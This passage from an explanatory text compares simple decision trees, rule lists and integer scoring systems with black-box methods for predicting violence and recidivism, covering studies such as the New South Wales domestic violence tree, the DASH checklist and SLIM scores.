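The software performed worse on new patients. In 2002 and 2003 the MacArthur researchers followed 102 patients whom it had rated low risk and 55 whom it had rated high risk. In the original data, 1% of the low-risk category and 64% of the high-risk category had been violent. Among the new patients the figures were 9% and 35%, and the AUC was 0.63. After reviewing the cases, the researchers adopted a slightly broader definition of violence, which raised the high-risk figure to 49% and the AUC to 0.70.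 The two categories still differed considerably, but a clinician who relied on the original percentages would have badly misjudged the risk of violence in both.

The tool had also become harder to follow. Monahan and colleagues acknowledged that even their single iterative tree, with 15 risk factors, might seem too complex for clinical practice without software to guide the interview. The software in the later test combined ten such trees, each starting from a different question, and added their results into a score from −10 to 10. The interview took only ten minutes on average, but the clinician was no longer following one line of questions to one answer. The researchers combined the trees to reduce overfitting, giving up some of the original appeal in the hope of better predictions.

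### A screener for sheriff's deputies

Police officers at a violent household have less time than hospital clinicians. In *Developing a Practical Forecasting Screener for Domestic Violence Incidents*, Berk, Sorenson and He (2004) set out to find about five questions that sheriff's deputies in Los Angeles County could ask and score at the scene. Existing questionnaires were too long, and the researchers found no proper test of how well any of them forecast future violence.

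Deputies tested about 30 questions on topics such as earlier violence, jealousy, drinking and weapons. The plan was to cover 1,500 households, but cooperation was patchy. The deputies returned forms for only 671 households, and 516 of those forms were complete. Over the next three months, 109 of those 516 households (21%) had another call to the sheriff's department. Most of these calls were probably about domestic violence, though the researchers could not be certain.

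Before building the tool, Berk and colleagues asked the department how it weighed a missed household against a false alarm. The department considered a miss several times worse but could not give an exact ratio, so the researchers worked with four: 1 to 1, 2 to 1, 5 to 1 and 10 to 1. The choice of ratio can change which prediction rule is better. A rule that never predicts another call would make 109 mistakes on these households, and a rule that always predicts one would make 407. But if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the 109 misses are as bad as 545 false alarms, so always predicting a call is the better rule.

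The same reasoning determines the label on each leaf of a tree. If a miss is R times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should flag a leaf whenever its risk is above 1 ÷ (1 + R). That threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, 33% for a ratio of 2 to 1, 17% for 5 to 1 and 9% for 10 to 1. The leaves in the invented tree have risks of 80%, 67%, 50% and 25%. At 2 to 1, the agency would flag the top three. At 5 to 1 it would flag all four, and the tree's questions would no longer affect the label. The card should state the ratio, because an officer can follow every step of a tree and still not know that someone at headquarters chose it.

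The finished screener needed only four of the questions, and a more complicated version forecast no better. According to Berk and colleagues, it correctly forecast later calls about 60% of the time, and calls involving a domestic violence misdemeanour or felony about 50% of the time. These figures have to be read alongside the number of false alarms, because a deputy who flagged 60% of households at random would also catch about 60% of the repeat calls. The finding about length is more useful to a police force, because if a few answers provide most of the information, asking deputies for 30 wastes their time and may well reduce the number who cooperate.

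### Is it good to resemble human judgement?

Some psychologists think that experienced decision-makers already use something like a very short tree. In *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003), Mandeep Dhami compared two models of how magistrates in two English courts decided on bail. One weighed and combined all the relevant information, as the principles of due process require. The other, a heuristic that used very few facts, predicted the magistrates' decisions better in both courts. Such a heuristic might be drawn as a tree with three questions, taken in order: whether the prosecution opposed unconditional bail, whether an earlier bench had refused it, and whether the police had refused it. The first "yes" would lead to a restrictive decision.

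Dhami described the magistrates as "passing the buck". They followed the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, whose decisions had no significant relationship to the characteristics of the case. A tree that imitated these magistrates would predict their decisions accurately and be easy to read and familiar to courts, but it would be a poor guide to whom to release.

Judges may not generally think this way. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) ran a similar comparison on 639 traffic court case files and did not reproduce Dhami's result. A model that weighed all the factors described the sentences at least as well as the heuristic did. Leiser and Schatzberg still thought it remarkable that the heuristic came close while using only a fraction of the facts. Since both models fit nearly equally well, we cannot tell from the files which one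 better reflects how the judges reasoned.

A decision tree resembles clinical judgement in form. Steadman and colleagues wanted a tool in which one answer determines the next question, but they used data on later violence to choose the questions. Dhami's tree has a similar form, but its content comes from the magistrates' decisions. A tree can therefore share the form of human judgement without repeating its mistakes. An agency should ask which outcome the tree was built to predict. If the outcome was a past decision by a judge or parole board, the tree will repeat whatever was wrong with those decisions. Arrest data have a milder version of this problem.

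Clinicians may be more willing to use a tool whose form is familiar, as Steadman and colleagues hoped, but familiarity can also make people less critical. A probation officer who sees a prior prison term at the top of a tree may accept the rest of the tree because the first question is the one they would have asked.

### Cut-offs, instability and short-sighted choices

In the invented tree, the estimated risk for a man who has been in prison before falls from 80% the day before his thirtieth birthday to 50% the day after, though nothing about him has changed enough to justify the drop. Points tables have cut-offs too, but each one usually changes the total only slightly, whereas a single cut-off in a tree can send a person down a branch with different questions.

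Cut-offs reduce accuracy more in some data than in others. In *Falling Trees*, Babbar, Boner and colleagues (2026) predicted deaths among intensive-care patients, using a sample in which half had died. XGBoost, a black-box method that combines many trees, was 78% accurate with the original measurements but only 73% accurate after the researchers converted them into yes-or-no facts. The best of the four small trees they displayed was 71% accurate, so most of the seven-point gap came from the conversion rather than the tree's size. The loss seems smaller with criminal records. Zeng and colleagues used yes-or-no facts for the prisoners released in 1994, and when they repeated the work with the original numbers, the results for most methods changed only slightly. The exception was drug arrests, one of the six outcomes, which two tree-growing methods predicted 4.6% better with the original numbers.

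Trees can also be unstable. The school dropout example in the previous section, where two halves of the same data produced different trees, is typical. The table of candidate questions shows how this happens. The question about prior prison has an impurity of 0.455, only slightly lower than the 0.457 for prior convictions. Suppose a clerk had failed to record an earlier prison term for two of the reoffenders. The prison question would then split the group 58/30 and 42/70, with an impurity of 0.460, and the convictions question would come first. Every question below it could then change as well. The new tree might be just as accurate overall, but some people would receive a different prediction because of two mistakes in other people's files. A tree may therefore leave out a fact that is nearly as informative as one it uses.

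The method described so far is also greedy, meaning that the computer picks the best question at each step without considering what it could ask next. This fails when two facts matter only in combination. Imagine 200 people on parole, half of whom live with their family. Half of each group committed their last offence against a relative. Living with family is dangerous for those offenders and protective for the others:

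| | Last offence against a relative | Last offence against someone else |
|---|---|---|
| Lives with family | 40 of 50 reoffend | 10 of 50 reoffend |
| Lives elsewhere | 10 of 50 reoffend | 40 of 50 reoffend |

Half of those who live with their family reoffend, and so do half of those who live elsewhere. The question about the victim also splits the group into two halves, each with a 50% reoffending rate. Neither question reduces impurity on its own, so a greedy method would pass over both for any third question that helped even slightly. Yet a tree that split on both in turn would predict correctly for 160 of the 200 people, and a probation officer would probably notice the pattern at once.

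Real data are rarely so extreme, but greedy methods have performed poorly at predicting recidivism. Zeng and colleagues could not tune two popular ones, CART and C5.0, to match the accuracy of the best methods.

### Searching whole trees

One remedy is to compare complete trees instead of choosing one question at a time. *EADTC*, a 2022 paper by Ma, Nakamura and colleagues, does this with an evolutionary algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with 100 trees and measures the accuracy of each. It then makes new trees by swapping branches between existing ones, favouring the more accurate trees, and occasionally changes a question or replaces a branch with a leaf. It stops after 200 consecutive rounds without improvement.

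They tested the method on the 1994 prison releases and on people released from Pennsylvania prisons to parole between 2006 and 2008, predicting rearrest within three years:

| AUC | 1994 releases | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy tree (CART) | 0.757 | 0.696 |
| Evolved tree | 0.760 | 0.707 |
| Random forest | 0.762 | 0.715 |
| Boosted trees | 0.769 | 0.718 |

The gap between the greedy tree and the random forest was small, and the evolved tree closed a little over half of it. Ma and colleagues allowed up to six questions in a row, so a tree could have as many as 64 leaves, too many for most people to keep in mind. An evolutionary search may also miss a better tree.

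Other researchers have developed methods that do guarantee the best tree of a given kind. They first state exactly what "best" means. Babbar and colleagues give the usual definition, which is the tree with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of leaves

where λ (lambda) is a penalty that the analyst chooses. When λ is 0.005, an extra leaf is worth having only if it corrects mistakes about more than 0.5% of the people in the data. With the invented group of 200, the calculation is:

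| Questions in the tree | Leaves | Misclassified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 (50%) | 0.500 + 0.005 = 0.505 |
| Prison | 2 | 70 (35%) | 0.350 + 0.010 = 0.360 |
| Prison, convictions | 3 | 60 (30%) | 0.300 + 0.015 = 0.315 |
| Prison, age, convictions | 4 | 60 (30%) | 0.300 + 0.020 = 0.320 |

The tree with three leaves scores best under the analyst's definition of optimal. The age question separates people with an 80% risk from people with a 50% risk, but it corrects no mistakes. With or without it, the tree predicts that everyone who has been in prison will reoffend, and it misclassifies 30 of them. An agency that needs only a yes-or-no flag loses nothing by dropping the question. A parole board that wants to know *how* risky someone is would lose a distinction it needs, and should ask for a tree that minimises errors in the estimated risks, because the certificate of optimality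 covers only the definition the analyst wrote down.

Even with a few dozen facts, there are too many possible trees to check one by one. The computer saves work by solving smaller problems, such as finding the best tree for people with no prior prison term, and storing each answer for reuse. It also rules out many trees at once. After finding the tree that scores 0.315, for example, it can ignore every tree with 63 or more leaves, because the penalty alone would be at least 63 × 0.005, or 0.315. It can also drop an unfinished tree if the leaves already in place misclassify so many people that no further questions could lower the score enough. Once the computer has checked or ruled out every tree, it has proved that no tree scores better on those data than the best one it found.

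### Rule lists and falling trees

A rule list is a one-sided tree. Each rule either settles the case or passes it to the next rule, so there is only one path to follow. Angelino and colleagues published an algorithm called CORELS in 2017 that finds the best possible rule list, with proof, from a set of candidate rules. Its best-known product comes from the Broward County data on people whom COMPAS had scored, and predicts arrest within two years:

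1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Anyone can apply this list in seconds and see what is objectionable about it. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences, but not for a woman of the same age and record. A judge might reject the list for that reason alone. If a black box treated young men the same way, the judge would need a separate statistical study to find out.

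CORELS orders its rules to minimise mistakes, so the rules that pick out the most dangerous people may not come first. In a *falling* rule list, the risk must decrease from each rule to the next, so a busy user can deal with the most urgent cases after one or two questions. Babbar and colleagues extend this idea to trees. Wherever one answer leads to a leaf and the other leads to more questions, the leaf's risk must be at least as high as that of every leaf beyond those questions. The invented tree with three leaves meets this condition because people who have been in prison get a risk of 67% immediately, and the leaves after the convictions question have risks of 67% and 25%.

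Their algorithm replaces the penalty on leaves with a penalty on forks where both answers lead to further questions. A small penalty allows a branching tree if it predicts well enough, and a large one makes the result a rule list. They compared it with an existing method for ordinary small trees on about 21 public datasets, averaging the results for each method over every model that scored within 1% of the best. Two of the datasets concern recidivism, the COMPAS data and one that the National Institute of Justice released for a forecasting contest.

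| Data | Model | Misclassified | Reoffenders missed | Average questions per reoffender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting contest | Ordinary small trees | 30.4% | 15.4% | 2.27 |
| | Falling trees | 30.5% | 12.6% | 2.79 |
| | Falling rule lists | 31.1% | 18.3% | 2.47 |
| COMPAS | Ordinary small trees | 33.0% | 38.8% | 2.70 |
| | Falling trees | 33.1% | 37.9% | 2.98 |
| | Falling rule lists | 34.9% | 36.0% | 3.08 |

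On the other datasets, falling trees generally classified high-risk cases in fewer questions than ordinary small trees, but on both recidivism datasets they needed more questions to classify a reoffender. This may be because no single question about a criminal record isolates a group at very high risk, so there is little to gain from putting the highest-risk group first.

The difference is at most about half a question, which matters only if each answer is hard to get, such as when it requires a call to another state's records office. The errors matter more. On the contest data, falling trees missed fewer reoffenders than ordinary small trees but misclassified about the same share of people overall, so they must have raised more false alarms. Police deciding whom to check on first might accept more false alarms in return for fewer missed reoffenders, but a court deciding whom to jail might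 not.

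## The New South Wales study of domestic violence reoffending

In their 2018 study, Wijenayake and colleagues gave interpretability and accuracy equal importance. They grew standard greedy decision trees and examined how small a tree could be before its predictions became much worse. Their published example has four leaves, so an officer could memorise it. However, a testing error made the largest trees look far more accurate than they were, and the percentages in the small tree overstate the risk of reoffending by a factor of four to nine.

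### The offenders and the model to beat

The records came from the NSW Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research. Fitzgerald and Graham had already used them in *Assessing the risk of domestic violence recidivism* (2016) to study 14,660 adults whom courts convicted of a domestic violence offence between January 2011 and June 2012 but did not send to prison. Within two years, 1,109 of them (8%) had a new conviction for a domestic offence involving violence, stalking or intimidation. Wijenayake and colleagues used a version of the data with 14,776 offenders, of whom 1,182 (also 8%) reoffended within 24 months. Only about half of victims in the state report domestic violence to the police, so both figures leave out a great deal of it.

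The data contain 11 facts about each offender. Four are personal: gender, age group, Indigenous status, and how disadvantaged the offender's postcode is. Two describe the current case: the number of offences and the number of breaches of a violence order. The other five count earlier convictions, serious violent offences, domestic property damage, prison sentences and bonds (sentences that leave the offender in the community on conditions).

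Fitzgerald and Graham fitted a logistic regression to these facts. They tested it by ten-fold cross-validation, fitting the model to nine tenths of the people, testing it on the remaining tenth, and repeating this until they had tested it on every tenth. The average AUC was 0.694, which became the benchmark for the trees.

Fitzgerald and Graham printed all the weights for this model, so anyone can work out a prediction, although Wijenayake and colleagues considered the model hard to interpret. For example, a non-Indigenous man of 20 from one of the least disadvantaged areas, with a single offence and no record, has a predicted risk of 3.4%. The calculation starts at −4.488, adds 0.373 for being male and 0.757 for being under 25, and converts the total of −3.358 to a percentage. The user needs a calculator and a table of 22 weights, which is inconvenient at a front door but manageable in an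 office.

### Balancing, dropping and capping

To deal with the class imbalance, Wijenayake and colleagues tried two ways of giving the computer equal numbers of reoffenders and others:

- Under-sampling keeps all 1,182 reoffenders and a random 1,182 of the 13,594 others. This makes 2,364 records and discards 91% of the people who did not reoffend.
- Over-sampling keeps everyone and copies the reoffenders until there are as many of them as of the others. This makes 27,188 records, in which each reoffender appears 11.5 times on average.

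They then split each balanced dataset at random, using 70% of the records to grow trees and 30% to test them.

To find out which facts mattered, the researchers grew a tree with all 11, dropped the fact that helped least to separate reoffenders from others, and grew a new tree with the remaining ten. They repeated this until one fact was left. They also capped the number of leaves at ten different values from 2 to 9,999, the highest being effectively no cap. The 11 sets of facts, ten caps and two ways of balancing gave 220 combinations of size and accuracy to compare.

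The four-leaf tree came from the over-sampled data and uses three facts:

1. Has the offender been sentenced to prison before? If yes, predict reoffending. If no, go to question 2.
2. Does the offender have any earlier conviction? If no, predict no reoffending. If yes, go to question 3.
3. Has the offender received two or more bonds in the past five years? If yes, predict reoffending. If no, predict no reoffending.

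Its AUC was 0.64. Adding more facts raised the AUC only to about 0.65 while the trees stayed small. But with all 11 facts, over-sampling and no cap, the trees grew to more than 4,000 nodes and the AUC rose to about 0.9.

### How much worse is the small tree?

Wijenayake and colleagues describe the four-leaf tree's AUC as less than 5% below the logistic regression's. The drop from 0.694 to 0.64 is actually 5.4 points, or 8% of the logistic regression's AUC. Even 8% understates the loss, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The logistic regression scored 0.194 above guessing and the tree scored 0.14 above guessing, so the tree lost about 28% of the advantage.

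The tree is probably better than its published AUC of 0.64. The published diagram shows how many reoffenders and others reached each leaf during training. Ranking people by the risk in their leaf gives an AUC of 0.67. Using only the yes-or-no labels, which treat the two "yes" leaves as equally risky and the two "no" leaves likewise, gives 0.635, so the researchers seem to have calculated their figure from the labels. The logistic regression's AUC of 0.694 used its full range of risks, so the fairer comparison is with 0.67. By that comparison, the tree's advantage over guessing is about 11% smaller than the regression's. The counts come from the training records, which could make 0.67 too high, but a tree with only four leaves has little opportunity to overfit.

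### Copies of the same person

Wijenayake and colleagues, however, got the AUC of 0.9 after copying the reoffenders' records before splitting the data, so copies of the same person's record ended up in both the training and the test data. If a reoffender has 11 records and one lands in the test data, the chance that none of the other ten is in the training data is 0.3^10, or about six in a million.

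A tree with thousands of leaves can score well by memorising records that have copies in both the training and test data. Suppose one reoffender is a woman over 45 from a wealthy suburb with four earlier convictions and one bond, and nobody else in the data matches her. About eight of her copies go into the training data, where they outnumber everyone else in their part of the tree, so the computer gives them a leaf labelled "reoffends". The other three or four go into the test data and reach the same leaf. They count as correct predictions, although the tree has only stored this woman's outcome and learned nothing about similar women.

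Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020), in *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, measured how much this error can inflate results. They generated 10,000 cases with five random numbers each and labelled 10% of the cases positive at random, so there was nothing to predict. The AUC was 0.95 when they over-sampled before splitting the data and 0.48 when they split first. Their over-sampling method created artificial cases resembling the real ones, whereas the New South Wales study used exact copies, which leak test cases into the training data even more directly.

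Vandewiele and colleagues also rebuilt 11 published studies that predicted premature birth from electrical recordings of the womb. Seven of these had reported AUCs, ranging from 0.89 to 0.99. The rebuilt methods came close to the published results only when the researchers over-sampled before splitting the data. When they split the data first, the AUCs for all 11 methods fell to between 0.47 and 0.62. The mistake had passed peer review at several well-regarded journals.

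The New South Wales results are consistent with the extra accuracy coming from recognising individuals. Under-sampling, which makes no copies, gave worse predictions than over-sampling when the trees used all 11 facts, but very similar predictions when they used only a few. Under-sampling also leaves far fewer people to learn from, which could also explain the worse predictions. Wijenayake and colleagues warned that the large trees using all 11 facts would probably overfit.

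The 0.9 is therefore no evidence of how well a large tree can predict reoffending by new offenders. This matters for the argument about interpretability because a fall from 0.9 to 0.64 would be a very large loss of predictive performance in exchange for a tree that fits on a card. The mistake made the study's case look weaker than it was. The only sound benchmark was the logistic regression, and the small tree came fairly close to it.

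### A leaf that reads 70%

The leak hardly affects the four-leaf tree, whose smallest leaf holds 1,604 training records. But balancing inflates the risks in its leaves, as it did in the invented tree in the previous section.

In a leaf where 70 of every 100 records belong to reoffenders, the 70 are copies of only about six real people (70 ÷ 11.5). The other 30 records are 30 different people. The true risk is therefore about 6 in 36, or 17%. The general rule uses odds, the number who reoffend divided by the number who do not:

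true odds = odds in the balanced data × (reoffenders ÷ others in the population)

For this leaf, the odds in the balanced data are 70 ÷ 30, or 2.33. Multiplying by 1,182 ÷ 13,594 gives 0.203, and converting back to a risk gives 0.203 ÷ 1.203, or 17%. The same calculation for the published tree gives:

| Offender's record | Share in the balanced data | Corrected risk | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier conviction | 28% | 3.3% | No |
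| Earlier conviction, no prison, fewer than two bonds | 46% | 6.9% | No |
| Earlier conviction, no prison, two or more bonds | 64% | 13.5% | Yes |
| Earlier prison sentence | 72% | 18.1% | Yes |

Fitzgerald and Graham published raw reoffending rates that provide a partial check. Among people with no earlier conviction, the rate was 3.4%, almost exactly the corrected figure. Among those with an earlier prison sentence, it was 13.8%, below 18.1%. Even if all 73 additional reoffenders in the later dataset had an earlier prison sentence, the rate would rise only to about 17%, so part of the gap remains unexplained.

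The labels are misleading too. The tree labels a leaf "reoffends" when its risk passes 50% in the balanced data, which corresponds to a true risk of 8%, the average for all offenders. The label therefore means only "riskier than average". An 8% threshold implies that a missed reoffender is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, by the rule in the previous section. That ratio came from the base rate, not from anyone's judgement of the harm. If police applied the tree to all 14,776 offenders, it would flag about 3,380 people. About 560 of them would reoffend, and the tree would miss another 620 reoffenders.

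The correction is easy to apply, but it does not guarantee accurate risk estimates. In simulations, *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) found that decision trees tended to overestimate risk when one outcome was rare, by as much as 23.4%. A safer method is to run people who were not used to grow the tree through it once and report the share of them in each leaf who reoffended.

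### Users, Indigenous offenders and postcodes

Wijenayake and colleagues wrote that such a small tree would "clearly be quite easy to interpret" for criminologists and police forces, but they did not ask any of them to use it. The tree's questions are easy to follow, but its numbers are hard to understand because the diagram puts 3,533 reoffenders in the prison leaf alone, three times as many as there were in the whole study. An officer who read that leaf correctly would conclude that a man with a prison record will probably reoffend, when more than four in five such men will not.

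The four-leaf tree doesn't use Indigenous status or postcode, but both were among the 11 candidate variables. In the over-sampled data, area disadvantage ranked fourth in importance on average and Indigenous status seventh. Earlier serious violence ranked last, even though 15% of people with such a conviction reoffended. This is probably because the counts of convictions and prison sentences already contained much of the same information. A police force that wanted a slightly larger tree could easily have ended up with one that uses where a man lives but not whether he has been convicted of serious violence.

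The logistic regression gave the 20-year-old with no record a risk of 3.4%. If he is Indigenous and lives in one of the most disadvantaged areas, the formula adds 0.470 and 0.388, and his risk rises to 7.6% although he has done nothing different. The four-leaf tree puts him in the same leaf either way, but it may still reproduce some of the disparity through criminal records.

Fitzgerald and Graham warned against relying on their model for Indigenous offenders. In the test data, 13.7% of Indigenous offenders reoffended but the model "predicted" 29.4%, while for other offenders the figures were 6.1% and 2.3%. They suggested that the small size of the Indigenous group might be responsible, but the same gap appears in the training data, which include about 2,500 Indigenous offenders. The predicted percentages also cannot be average risks, because a logistic regression that includes Indigenous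 status always reproduces each group's average rate in the data it was fitted to. They are more likely the share of each group above a cut-off that flagged about 7.5% of all offenders. If so, the model flagged Indigenous offenders about 13 times as often as others, although they reoffended only a little over twice as often. A modest difference in average risk can become a much larger difference in who gets flagged when an agency looks only at the highest predicted risks.

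### The DASH checklist in Manchester

Most police forces in England and Wales have relied on a checklist called DASH (Domestic Abuse, Stalking, Harassment and Honour-Based Violence). An officer asks the victim 27 questions, such as whether the abuse is getting worse, and then grades the case as standard, medium or high risk. DASH is a form of structured professional judgement, so the officer decides the grade without a formula that links it to the answers. A victim can therefore understand every question and still not know why the officer chose "medium".

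In *Comparing Conventional and Machine-Learning Approaches to Risk Assessment in Domestic Abuse Cases*, Grogger, Gupta and colleagues (2020) checked these grades against later calls to Greater Manchester Police. They counted a case as repeat violence if the same couple had another incident involving an injury or a sexual offence within a year, which happened after 11.8% of calls. Officers had graded 8.5% of all calls as high risk, and only 11.2% of those followed by repeat violence. Grading calls at random would have done almost as well, with an AUC of 0.5 compared with the officers' 0.515.

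That figure may be somewhat too harsh. Grogger and colleagues merged the standard and medium grades, which discards any information gained by separating them. A high grade also brings the victim extra help, and if that help prevents an attack, a correct grade looks like a false alarm. Inconsistent grading is harder to excuse. They cite a 2014 inspection in which ten of 28 forces graded fewer than 10% of cases as high risk, while three graded more than 80% as high risk.

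They then fitted a logistic regression and a random forest to the DASH answers. Unlike the New South Wales study, they kept all calls from the same couple in either the training or the test data, and they balanced only the training data. When they treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm, 7.7% of the calls that the logistic regression cleared were followed by repeat violence, compared with 7.9% for the forest, so the more complicated model did no better. Both models did better than the officers' grades, for which the figure was 11.5%, but largely because they flagged many more calls. The forest flagged about half of them. When the models flagged only as many calls as the officers had, the figure was about 11%.

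Two-year criminal histories predicted repeat violence better than the DASH questionnaire did, and adding the DASH answers helped only slightly. This supports the choice of facts in the New South Wales tree, since police can look up a criminal record before they arrive. Grogger and colleagues suggested using criminal records to decide which calls to answer first, and designing a better questionnaire to identify false alarms afterwards.

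The study's logistic regression also shows that a readable formula can be confusing. A "yes" to any DASH question, taken alone, was associated with more repeat violence. But when the model included the other answers, some weights became negative, including the weight for the victim being very frightened. An officer who saw that fear lowered the score would reasonably suspect a mistake.

### What police use now

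In 2025 the British safeguarding minister, Jess Phillips, admitted that DASH "doesn't work" but said she had to make the best of it until she could replace it, according to the BBC's *Domestic abuse screening tool doesn't work, minister says*. Of the 39 police forces that answered the BBC's requests for information, 20 still used DASH. The BBC also cited a 2022 analysis by academics in Manchester and Seville, who found that officers had given a standard or medium risk grade to 96% of the victims later judged to be at high risk.

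SafeLives, the charity that first developed DASH, defended the checklist for "its simplicity, its universality and its accessibility", and attributed the failures partly to outdated content and partly to how people use it. SafeLives' *Risk pathways and our position on DASH* adds that the checklist supports professional judgement and does not replace it. That is a fair description of the design, but the Manchester results reflect the checklist and professional judgement used together.

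Some victims may not answer the questions. Ngozi Fulani, who runs a charity for victims of African and Caribbean heritage, said that mistrust of the police may make DASH ineffective for many of them (The Star, *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool*, 2025). In Manchester, about 10% of the questionnaires had no answers. In the random forest, a missing answer about strangulation predicted more repeat violence than either a "yes" or a "no", so an officer who finds a missing answer reassuring may underestimate the risk.

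The police's preferred replacement is another questionnaire, DARA, which has more open questions and pays more attention to controlling behaviour. Devon & Cornwall Police say they switched to it on 30 June 2025. The College of Policing reports that in a pilot, the proportion of officers who reached the same decision about risk as an expert rose by 38%. This figure measures agreement with experts rather than later violence, so DARA could make officers more consistent without making them better at prediction. Spanish police already use an algorithmic system, VioGén, but the College does not believe that existing predictive models can replace the interview with the victim, according to the National Police Chiefs' Council's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* (2025).

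In New South Wales, NSW Police Force's *Domestic and Family Violence Guidelines* direct officers to the Domestic Violence Safety Assessment Tool. According to the NSW Department of Communities and Justice, the state has also developed a Common Approach to Risk and Safety, and in June 2025 the minister asked a special adviser to study how other parts of Australia had introduced such frameworks. The four-leaf tree would not suit this work without changes, because it describes people whom a court had convicted and left in the community in 2011 and 2012. Police called to a home often meet a man with no conviction, and the tree would label every such man "no".

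## How much accuracy a simple model gives up

The four-leaf tree in New South Wales predicted somewhat worse than a logistic regression, but a black box might have predicted much better than either. Researchers were already debating whether black boxes have such an advantage in 2013. Richard Berk and Justin Bleich argued that agencies need machine learning methods such as random forests because they are substantially more accurate. Nikolaj Tollenaar and Peter van der Heijden concluded that modern methods had "no real advantage over logistic regression", as long as the analyst prepares the data properly.

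Zeng and colleagues thought that how much accuracy a simple model gives up depends on the decision it informs, because a method could be good at identifying most future reoffenders for a support programme but poor at avoiding false alarms at sentencing. They therefore compared methods across the full range of trade-offs between missed reoffenders and false alarms.

### Nine methods and six outcomes

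The researchers used the records of 33,796 people who left prison in 1994, each reduced to 48 yes-or-no facts about characteristics such as age, sex, time served and past arrests. They used nine methods to predict six outcomes, all arrests within three years of release. They ran every method 19 times on each outcome, changing how heavily a missed reoffender counted relative to a false alarm, which produced 1,026 models. They trained each model on two thirds of the prisoners and tested it on the other third.

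Eight of the methods were standard. The ninth, SLIM (Supersparse Linear Integer Model), produces scoring systems. Analysts have usually made points tables by fitting a logistic regression, dropping the small weights and rounding the rest. Nobody then checks whether a different set of whole numbers would have predicted better. SLIM searches among the whole-number scores themselves for the one with the lowest value of

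(W⁺ × reoffenders missed + W⁻ × others flagged) ÷ N + C × number of facts used

N is the number of people in the data. W⁺ and W⁻ are the weights on the two kinds of error and always add up to 2, so setting both to 1 gives the plain error rate. C is a penalty for each fact the model uses, like the penalty on leaves in the search for the best tree.

Zeng and colleagues set C so low that SLIM would never lose accuracy just to use fewer facts. They instead kept the scores short by allowing at most eight facts, each worth a whole number of points between −10 and 10. The search is slow, and in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the number of facts. They stopped it after four hours, so better scores than the ones they published may exist.

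This is their score for an arrest for any offence:

| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +2 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +2 |
| A prior arrest for a misdemeanour | +1 |
| No prior arrests | −1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

The score predicts an arrest if the total is more than 1. A 45-year-old man with six prior arrests, one of them for a misdemeanour, has 2 + 1 − 1 = 2 points, so the score predicts an arrest. If none of the six was for a misdemeanour, he has 1 point and it predicts no arrest. A 30-year-old man with three prior arrests can't get more than 1 point, so it predicts no arrest.

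The score flags people with five or more prior arrests, except those aged 40 or over who have no misdemeanour arrest. It also flags anyone aged 18 to 24 with at least one prior arrest, and no one else.

### How close the scores came

| Arrest within three years for | Base rate | SLIM (AUC) | Best of the nine | Random forest | Greedy tree (CART) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 59.0% | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
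| Drug offence | 20.0% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| General violence | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Domestic violence | 3.5% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Sexual violence | 3.0% | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fatal violence | 0.7% | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

SLIM came within 0.02 of the best method for five of the six outcomes. For the sixth, fatal violence, it was 0.08 behind, but the test group contained fewer than 80 people arrested for murder or manslaughter, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size. Zeng and colleagues also ran five smaller tests within the training data. SLIM scored between 0.61 and 0.69 in these tests and averaged 0.65, while the best methods averaged 0.67.

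Complicated models can predict poorly. The random forest was little better than guessing for sexual violence and no better for fatal violence, while logistic regression reached 0.72 and 0.68. The greedy trees did worst. For the three rarest outcomes, they almost always predicted that nobody would be arrested, however heavily missed reoffenders were penalized. Zeng and colleagues blame the greedy search rather than trees in general.

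The AUC of 0.72 for any offence comes from 19 scores, each with its own balance of errors. The five-line score alone, used as a yes-or-no flag, has an AUC of 0.66. The comparison is still fair, since Zeng and colleagues measured every method in the same way. But an agency that adopts one score gets only that score's balance of errors, and would need another score for a different decision.

Using only yes-or-no facts may also have lowered the black boxes' accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues gave the other methods actual ages and numbers of arrests, the random forest and the boosted trees rose to 0.75 for any offence. They did not rerun SLIM, but the gap from its original 0.72 grows from 0.01 to 0.03, about an eighth of the black boxes' advantage over guessing. The best result for most of the other outcomes hardly changed. Adding race, which they had originally left out, made a negligible difference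 for most methods.

Some of the accuracy loss that people blame on simplicity comes from shortening a model badly. Lasso logistic regression can drop facts by shrinking their weights to zero. When Zeng and colleagues limited it to eight facts, its AUC fell by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the outcome. SLIM, which had the same limit from the start, matched or beat the shortened regression on all six outcomes.

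### The same results in people

Of every 1,000 people who left prison in 1994, police arrested 590 again within three years. Zeng and colleagues printed three short models for this outcome: the five-line score, a small greedy tree and a five-line lasso regression. Applied to 1,000 people with that base rate, they would give these results:

| Model | Reoffenders flagged | Reoffenders missed | Others flagged | Total mistakes |
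|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-line score | 452 | 138 | 182 | 320 |
| Small tree | 467 | 123 | 196 | 319 |
| Five-line regression | 418 | 172 | 180 | 352 |
| Flag everyone | 590 | 0 | 410 | 410 |

The tree catches 15 more reoffenders than the score and wrongly flags 14 more people. The two are almost equally accurate overall, so the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

Zeng and colleagues find the score easier to read than the tree. In the tree, the effect of a prisoner's age depends on prior arrests, and on one branch, being 40 or over only leads to another question, about misdemeanours. A parole officer can follow one prisoner's path but has to compare several branches to learn whether being older counts for or against people. In the score, the minus sign next to "aged 40 or over" shows this immediately.

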